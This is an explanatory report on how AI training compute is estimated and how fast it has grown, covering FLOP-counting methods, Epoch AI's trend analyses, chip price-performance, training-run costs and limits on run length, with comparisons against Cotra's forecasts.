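When a language model processes a token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Engineers call this the forward pass. During training a backward pass follows, which works out how to change the parameters so that the model's error shrinks. It takes two calculations in each layer of the network, one for the layer's parameters and one for the layer's inputs, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter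 for every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If developers train on the same text several times, each pass counts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The shortcut doesn't suit every network. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that image networks apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so one must count connections instead of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count. The tables that convert words into numbers hold parameters but require almost no arithmetic. For the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, a layer-by-layer count gives 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, nearly 40% more, because those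 tables hold over a quarter of the model's parameters. In a model the size of GPT-3, their share is negligible.

A mistake in the calculation can cause a much larger error. One of the guide's worked examples, for a hypothetical network that processes sequences of images, squares the height and width of the image, whereas the guide's own table of formulas squares the width of a small filter. The result is about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 700 times the correct count. The same wrong formula appears in the database's current documentation. It may never have affected a real entry, but it shows why the notes attached to entries are useful.

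### Working from the hardware

The second method multiplies chips, training time, peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. OpenAI reported that a large version of ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures, took roughly 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, this gives

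2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI had to assume both the 16-bit format and the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed achieved in training. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Reported utilisation for large models ranges from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and Epoch AI now treats 30 to 50% as typical. If the true rate is in that typical range, a guess within the range is off by at most a factor of 1.7.

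The number format can matter more. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100 chip, but its developers did not say which format they used, and the choice could change the estimate fourfold. By default, Epoch AI assumes 32-bit numbers for work before 2019 and 16-bit numbers for later models from large companies, which have engineers to optimise training. Most of the few PhD students it asked had not tried to optimise their training runs. If a paper does not name the chip, Epoch AI recommends using the average speed of the chips in other papers from that year.

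The hardware method usually requires guesses, so Epoch AI counts operations when it can. It labels each entry "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. An estimate based on fully reported details is labeled "confident". The estimate for GPT-4 is labeled "speculative" because Epoch AI inferred the chips and the training time from second-hand reports.

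Both methods measure only the compute used in the final training run. They leave out failed runs, smaller trial models and the repeated runs that researchers use to choose settings.

### When a developer discloses nothing

OpenAI has not said how it trained GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. To estimate the training compute, Epoch AI studied the computing cluster, using satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and an outside estimate of its size. It concluded that OpenAI had probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, the low figures give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high figures give 5 × 10²⁶. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the future of compute growth, gives a separate estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶. That estimate also starts from the size of the cluster, so its agreement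 with Epoch AI's range is weaker confirmation than a fully independent estimate would provide.

When even the cluster is unknown, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores:

1. Staff collect the scores of models whose training compute they know, on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. They read the curve backwards, from the undisclosed model's score to the compute that would usually produce it.
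4. They check the method by leaving out some of the scores and seeing whether the results hold up.

Epoch AI has also used scores to find large models. To list models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it searched leaderboards for any model that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed that amount.

Because this method infers compute from scores, it overestimates the compute used by a developer whose unusually good algorithms get high scores from little compute. The anchors model multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency, so using these estimates in it would count that efficiency twice. Epoch AI reduces the error by fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency, but developers that don't disclose their compute usually don't disclose their efficiency either. Epoch AI also tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how scores depend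 on compute.

### Fitting a trend

Sevilla and colleagues plotted the logarithm of estimated training compute for many models against publication date and fitted a straight line. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, so a slope of 0.6 means that compute doubles every six months.

Random errors in individual estimates hardly change the fitted trend line. The computation used to train the models from 2010 to 2022 spans nearly eight orders of magnitude, and the researchers thought most of their estimates were accurate within a factor of two. They based this on how much their two estimation methods had differed when applied to the same papers. To get a margin of error, they refitted the line 1,000 times to random resamples of the models, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two.

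This procedure cannot detect an error that changes over time. If estimates were accurate in 2020 but three times too high by 2025, true growth of 4 times per year would appear to be 5 times per year. Such a change is a real possibility because developers disclose least about their newest models.

The choice of models also affects the slope. Sevilla and colleagues chose notable systems much as they had for the parameter counts, but recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so they relied on their own judgement for 2020 onward. They then removed any model trained with unusually little compute, defined as more than two standard deviations below the average of models published within a year and a half of it. This excluded 5 of the 123 models, mostly in fields new to machine learning, such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They kept the unusually large models because they were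 advancing the field.

The paper dates the start of deep learning to 2010, although many accounts start with AlexNet in 2012. Researchers were already training neural networks on GPUs by 2010, some with highly competitive results. The choice makes almost no difference to the doubling time of training compute, which is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012. Training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models. Game-playing systems showed no consistent trend.

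### Three eras

The paper's main results are these, with 95% intervals for the doubling times:

| Period | Models | OOM per year | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | all (19) | 0.2 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | regular-scale (72) | 0.6 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months |
| September 2015 to 2022 | large-scale (16) | 0.4 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months |

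Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

The third row begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. From late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than models on the usual trend. Sevilla and colleagues treated these as a separate group, in which compute grew more slowly.

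OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months was much shorter than any of these. In their summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues concluded that forecasts using OpenAI's figure had overstated the pace by about a factor of two. Over ten years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 40 billion, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about one million.

### Reconciling the boom with the stall

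In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's series and argued that growth had stalled almost as soon as OpenAI published its trend. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. At OpenAI's pace, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. Lyzhov estimated that the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 was over two years.

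Sevilla and colleagues could reproduce something close to OpenAI's figure from their own data. When they used only models from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. They saw two ways to explain why it does not hold later:

- There is one trend, which slowed after 2017 from a doubling about every four months to one about every five.
- There are two trends, and OpenAI's series mixed them. It began with ordinary models and ended with large-scale ones, so the line through it was too steep.

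They favoured two trends because a single trend had failed to predict the years after 2017, and because they thought a sharp change in funding explained the large-scale models. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. These estimates are rough, and Cotra had put AlphaStar at about $1 million.

Much of the conflict, though, comes from a single system, AlphaGo Zero, which used an extraordinary amount of compute for 2017. Growth looks rapid in a series that ends near it and stalled in a comparison that starts from it. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at models that set a new record for compute, the doubling time after 2015 was about a year if they included AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, and close to the earlier doubling time of roughly seven months if they excluded them. The effect of these outliers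 explains both earlier findings without a separate category of model.

The researchers were "not confident" in the large-scale category. They had first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a statistical cut-off that reproduced the selection. About a dozen models could reasonably go on either side. Moving the cut-off changed the group from 20 models to 32 but its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the growth rate depends little on the exact cut-off. The paper included too few large models to establish whether they should be a separate category at all. The researchers thought the group's slower growth might be noise, or might reflect the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building very large clusters, limited budgets, or large models that companies did not make public.

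### The 2024 update

Two years later, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. It replaced the old category of large-scale models with "frontier" models, defined as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. This rule is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. The doubling times below are converted from growth rates.

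| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Frontier (top 10) | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
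| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI recommended summarizing the growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times per year. Language models had grown much faster, but Epoch AI set that growth aside as a period of catching up, since they started small and reached the frontier around the time of GPT-3. The compute used to train the top models had grown about fivefold a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold at Meta, with wide margins of error.

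Using any cut-off from 5 to 20 instead of ten gives frontier growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times per year. Including the AlphaGo systems, which the table leaves out, makes more difference, lowering growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times per year. Either way, the update found strong evidence that frontier growth had slowed around 2018. Lyzhov had therefore been partly right, since the old pace ended, although growth continued. The slowdown may have occurred because early deep learning experiments were small for the hardware of the time and could grow quickly until they needed dedicated clusters, at around 10²² FLOP, but Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

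As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3 at 4 to 5 times per year, which gives a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵. This is a lenient test, since GPT-4 was in the data used to estimate the growth rate. A forecaster using only data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between 3.2 times per year, the rate for notable models, and 6.9, the rate for frontier ones. Those rates give about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold difference.

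GPT-4.5 is a fairer test because it came out after the update. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4 to 5 times per year gives 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2025, which overlaps well with the range of 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ calculated from GPT-4.5's hardware.

### The figure for late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth in training compute for frontier language models (the top five by compute) at 5 times per year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. The total rise since 2020 was about 10,000-fold. The choice of starting year makes little difference to the trend. When Epoch AI broke compute growth into its causes, it got much the same result starting from 2017, 2018 or 2019.

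Cotra's values for spending and hardware prices, which together determine training compute, imply that it grows about 5.3 times per year up to 2025. After that, they imply growth of 1.7 times per year if spending doubles every 2.5 years, or 1.9 times if it doubles every two years. The measured trend closely matches her rate up to 2025. The largest training run she expected to be affordable in 2025, at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, also falls within the range for GPT-4.5. Her forecast of training compute did well for its first five years, though she had described the estimates behind it as rough.

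It is much harder to tell whether growth has slowed since 2025, as she expected. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4.5, the largest run would use between 2 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The hardware for a run in that range exists. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 35% utilisation. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them has trained a model on that scale.

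Chip supply will eventually limit the trend. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 per year. If the computation used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 5 per year and the run takes the same time, its share of the world's AI chips must about double each year.

### The missing models

Estimates of training computation have become scarcest for the models that matter most to the trend. Ritchie (2026) pointed out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Epoch AI has no estimate for half of the models charted by the website Our World in Data. No leading model has a figure directly from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a crude estimate. Ritchie argued that companies could publish the numbers within a day, since they already have to know them for regulators.

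The fivefold trend since 2020 therefore draws mostly on older models, plus recent ones from more open developers, so it is good evidence about 2020 to 2024 but weak evidence about 2026.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train its models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

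The statement does not rule out some much larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers, but now thought several of them were probably below 10²⁶. He suspected he had been wrong about the number format, among other things. Newer chips can perform at least twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can yield very different totals. Epoch AI's database counts every operation the same, whatever its precision.

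### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then refine it for use in post-training. Post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so anyone estimating the total could ignore post-training.

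Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive, which led to "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques could reduce the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The new techniques might have matched its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

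OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken about 100 times more compute than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Instead, GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI would have needed more time, experiments and training tasks to apply the new training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and that competition from Anthropic left it little time.

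Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute quickly, perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon make up much of the total, and the growth could not continue for much more than a year. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but has not published their training compute, so the prediction remains untested.

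GPT-5 is part of a wider split between the models trained with the most compute and those that perform best. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold each year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger models and did not clearly outperform its rivals. A trend in the top five or ten models by compute still measures how much compute developers can afford, which the crossing rule requires, but it has become a poorer guide to how much compute the most capable models use.

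Post-training also makes the total harder to define. The formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token covers text that the model trains on. In reinforcement learning the model also generates attempts, some of which may be discarded in training, and outsiders rarely know how many it generated. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, a distinct phase of training that starts from a pretrained model, in a separate column from training compute. It isn't obvious which column a long reinforcement learning stage belongs in. A developer may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

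The 2024 update excluded AlphaGo Zero partly because it learned by intensive reinforcement learning and used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI called it a "non-central" example of modern machine learning. Language models have since moved toward this kind of training, so future analysts will find it harder to justify excluding such systems.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, is an alternative measure with the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published this figure for their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosures because companies rarely share such data, but noted that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Loss alone is also not enough to determine training compute, because better algorithms and data reduce loss too.

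The final training run may be a shrinking part of what developers do with their chips. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final run of its flagship model became smaller. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presented estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. A developer's total compute is easier to estimate than a single secret run, because chip sales and data centres leave public traces. But the total only puts an upper limit on the largest run that somebody can afford, which is the quantity in Cotra's model.

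## Measuring chip prices and spending on training

Training compute grows when developers spend more on a run, when each dollar buys more computation, or when a run lasts longer. Cotra forecast spending and prices separately, so the fivefold yearly growth in training compute is not enough to show whether either forecast was right.

The split depends on how one counts spending. If a developer buys a cluster of chips for a run, then

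training compute = cost of the cluster × peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × length of the run

A developer can also rent chips by the hour, or charge the run only for the part of the chips' useful life that it takes up, which accountants call amortizing the cost. A longer run then costs more, so its length is already part of the spending:

training compute = cost of the run × FLOP per dollar

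Cotra's model has this second form, because she priced computation by the rental hour.

Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute into physical factors, using models in the top ten by training compute since 2018. The number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 per year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest. Utilisation may also have risen by a factor of about 1.1 per year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. Faster chips can cost more, so researchers also need chip prices to measure how much computation a dollar buys.

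### Price-performance of GPUs

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each chip's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted an exponential trend, in which FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. AI Impacts had found about half that pace for 32-bit operations.

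The result almost exactly matches the 2.5 years that Cotra assumed for the period from 2025. She had thought progress would have to speed up to reach that figure, but if Hobbhahn and Besiroglu are right, the existing trend only had to continue.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also fitted trends to two smaller groups. The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable models, and 2.95 years for the chips that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month. The interval for the first group runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the data do not show that these chips improved faster than others. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the shorter doubling time was partly due to laboratories moving to better chips over time, and they recommended 2.5 years as the general figure.

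Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips common in machine learning from 2010 to 2023, including Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which the earlier study left out. For the 33 chips with enough price data, FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, compared with 2.5 years for GPUs in general. The interval around the 2.1-year estimate, 1.6 to 2.9 years, again includes the slower rate.

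### Choices that change the answer

Both studies measured speed on 32-bit numbers, although developers had largely moved to 16-bit formats for training large models. Many recent chips have tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications that make up most of training. On average, a chip with tensor cores performs 16-bit operations about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones, and Nvidia's H100 does so about 15 times as fast. At a doubling every 2.1 years, an eightfold gain equals a little over six years of ordinary progress. A trend in 32-bit speed omits this gain, while extrapolating a trend that switches formats partway through assumes that a one-time gain could continue.

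Cotra treats the gain from specialised chips as a one-time sixfold increase, separate from her long-run trend. This seems the better approach, because number formats can shrink only so far before they become too imprecise for training. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises Huang's law, the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, partly on these grounds. Comparisons that mix formats from 16 bits down to 4 give nearly twice the rate of progress that the study found. Within a single format, the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 1.44 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.69 years for 32-bit numbers. These figures measure only speed, so the gain per dollar would be smaller if chip prices rose.

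Prices are also hard to establish. Large buyers negotiate privately, and Google long offered its TPUs only for rent. The 2023 study used release prices where it could, spread over an assumed two years of use. For chips available only for rent, it started from Google's cloud prices and assumed that 40% was profit. A different assumed profit margin would change the estimate for a chip, but would affect the trend only if margins had changed over time.

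If training always achieved the same share of a chip's peak speed, achieved speed per dollar would grow at the same rate as peak speed per dollar. But the memory bandwidth of machine learning chips, the rate at which they can move data to and from memory, doubled only about every four years, while their speed doubled every 2.3 years. If data transfer increasingly limits training, achieved speed per dollar will grow more slowly than peak speed per dollar. The few figures that Epoch AI has collected on utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, suggest a slight rise instead, so engineers seem to have compensated for the slower growth in bandwidth so far.

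### The estimate from chip sales

A list of chips gives equal weight to one that sold in the millions and one that hardly anybody bought. Epoch AI has since calculated what buyers actually got, using estimated sales of 24 types of AI chip from 2023 to 2025:

price-performance in a quarter = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total spent on them

To compare number formats, it multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers therefore gets the same score for both.

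On this measure, price-performance grew by 49% per year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, growth was 45% per year. Price-performance grew by only 6% per year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% per year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Part of the flat stretch comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American limits on exports to China. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for about a tenth of all spending in mid-2024. Without it, growth from early 2023 to mid-2024 would still have been slow, at about 12% per year.

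| Chips | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 1.33 times |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.1 years | 1.40 times |
| Best-value GPU each month | 2006–2021 | 3.0 years | 1.26 times |
| 33 machine learning chips | 2010–2023 | 2.1 years | 1.39 times |
| All AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 1.49 times |
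| **Cotra's assumption** | **from 2025** | **2.5 years** | **1.32 times** |

The newest estimated rate is faster than Cotra's and its interval excludes her figure, but it covers only three years and one major change of chip generation. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% per year. The fitted trend is steeper because most of the rise came in a few quarters in the middle. By the last quarter of 2025, the switch to Blackwell was nearly complete, and performance per dollar was only about 3% higher than in the previous quarter.

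A comparison over a longer period supports a rate near 49% per year. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as fast, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years. That includes a one-time gain from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. Underlying progress has probably been somewhat faster than Cotra assumed, but by less than the headline figure implies. Even if 49% growth lasted for 25 years, it would add only about 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) to her forecast.

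Estimates of performance per dollar also depend on whether they use the best chip or the average purchase. Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average chip bought in late 2025. But Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, whereas its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. A developer renting a TPU from Google would therefore not get all of that advantage.

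Cotra's assumed level of FLOP per dollar for 2025 was also close. An H100 cost about $26,000 that year and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation for two years, it delivers about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Servers and networking roughly double the cost, which reduces this to about 4 × 10¹⁷, the value she assumed. The average dollar spent on chips in late 2025 bought more than twice as much. Her figure is in 2020 dollars, and the result also depends on how long a chip stays in use, so this checks only the order of magnitude.

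### What a training run costs

The most detailed study of spending comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They estimated the cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each in the top ten by training compute when it came out. They began with the price of the chips and added the cost of servers and networking. Then they charged each run for the value that the hardware lost while the run was using it:

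cost of run ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The factor 0.32 comes from assuming that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of value per year because newer chips offer more for the same money. Under that assumption, a chip is worth 72% of its original price after a year. The cost of electricity is added separately.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. If the chips had been on sale for two years when training began, they were then worth about $420 million. Over the roughly 95 days of training, the hardware would have lost 8.4% of that value, or $35 million. Electricity brings the total to about $40 million, the published estimate. OpenAI, or whoever owned the chips, had to spend 20 times that amount upfront but could use them again afterwards.

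The estimated cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4 times per year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues checked this against cloud rental prices, which gave almost the same growth (2.5 times per year) but costs about twice as high on average. They consider the rental figures too high for frontier developers, which own their chips or negotiate private deals. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs changes the trend more, raising growth to about 3 times per year. Google did not sell TPUs, so the researchers had to estimate their cost.

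Chips made up 44% of the cost of the final run on average. The rest of the servers took 29%, networking between them 17% and energy 9%. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development process, including experiments, failed attempts and staff:

| Part of development cost | Share across GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47 to 64% |
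| Research and development staff, including shares in the company | 29 to 49% |
| Energy | 2 to 6% |

The staff cost estimates are the weakest. Cottier and colleagues started from the number of people credited on each paper and guessed what share of their time each person gave to the project, with a range of 5 to 80% for most models. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share partly because its paper credits 941 people. The crossing rule does not include staff costs, though they affect whether a company can afford the whole project.

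By late 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5 times per year, a figure it gave alongside its estimate of compute growth for frontier language models since 2020. The older figure starts in 2016 and includes game-playing and image models, so spending growth may not have sped up. For comparison, the hardware cost of developing a GPT model, including experiments, rose from about $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, or about 3 times per year.

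If the cost of the most expensive training run grows by a factor of 2.4 per year, it would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027. Cotra expected a $1 billion run in 2025. In *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to around $400 million. That run would cost about $800 million at rental prices, which are closer to what Cotra had in mind. Her forecast was therefore a little early but right about the scale of spending, at least for runs with cost estimates.

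The record has risen tenfold since GPT-4, but growth of 3.5 times per year would have raised it about 65-fold, so the 3.5 figure is a poor guide to recent years. Growth in spending may have slowed, or the developers of the most expensive runs may have disclosed too little for an estimate.

### Checking the split

If the cost of a run grows 3.5 times per year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, training compute should grow

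3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times per year

The measured rate is 5. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better price-performance for the rest.

This is a weak test, since Cotra's price assumption would also give a result close to 5 (3.5 × 1.32 = 4.6). The periods also differ, because the price estimate starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. And Epoch AI often derives both the cost and the compute of a run from the same count of chip-hours, so an error in that count would raise or lower both, and the check would not reveal it.

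Epoch AI's training compute figures and its price measure also treat number formats differently. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers raises the operation count in the compute figures but not the score in the price measure, so the calculation would miss that gain.

Still, the split shows that Cotra's forecast is most vulnerable in its spending projections, which account for all of the sharp slowdown in training compute that her model implies after 2025.

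### The length of a training run

Astral Codex Ten lists run length among the things that Cotra left out. The omission matters less than it might seem, because she counted spending by the hour, and a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Anyone who puts measured trends into her model has to add run length as a separate factor if the trend is in the cost of buying the cluster, but not if it is in the cost of a run, which already includes run length.

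Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase cost of clusters grew 2.5 times per year. Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times per year since 2020. The product of these rates is 3.5 times per year, which matches the growth in the cost of a training run. The match is partly luck, because the two estimates cover different periods and models. But it suggests that more than a quarter of the growth in spending on a run has come from using hardware for longer rather than buying more of it.

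Longer runs let a developer use more computation without extra chips or power, but this cannot continue for long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explained why. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the most computation possible by a deadline T. If it buys chips and starts at time S, each dollar yields

FLOP per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the FLOP per dollar per year that chips deliver at time zero, and g is the yearly growth rate of price-performance, as a natural logarithm. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length:

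T − S = 1 / g

With price-performance doubling every 2.46 years, g is 0.281 and the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. A longer run would achieve less than one that started later on better chips.

Better algorithms strengthen the case for waiting, because a developer largely commits to its methods when a run begins. Their growth rate adds to g. Epoch AI's more recent calculation uses growth of 1.35 times per year for hardware and 3 times per year for algorithmic efficiency:

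1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 / (0.30 + 1.10) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The interval is wide, at 6 to 14 months, mostly because the growth of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Sevilla and colleagues also considered rising budgets, which give a developer another reason to wait if it cannot add chips once a run has started. In that case, their 2022 figures give a limit on run length of 6.5 months. If the developer can add chips as money comes in, the limit rises to about 10 months. Epoch AI now thinks developers can add chips during a run, so it leaves budgets out of its main estimate.

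The argument simplifies how developers behave. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so waiting another month usually brings no better hardware. The fixed budget also ignores that a cluster remains useful after a run. Neither point changes the limit much, because hardware contributes little to it. With algorithmic progress alone, the best run length would be 1/1.10 years, or 11 months. Developers also have commercial reasons to finish sooner, since a model brings in no revenue during training.

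The largest runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI has training times for some of them:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
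| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

Training runs became about six times longer between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and have stayed near three months since, at least for these models. The longer runs in the data are mostly from developers with fewer chips, such as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which trained Falcon-180B for 180 days. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that practical limits on run length took effect well before the theoretical one.

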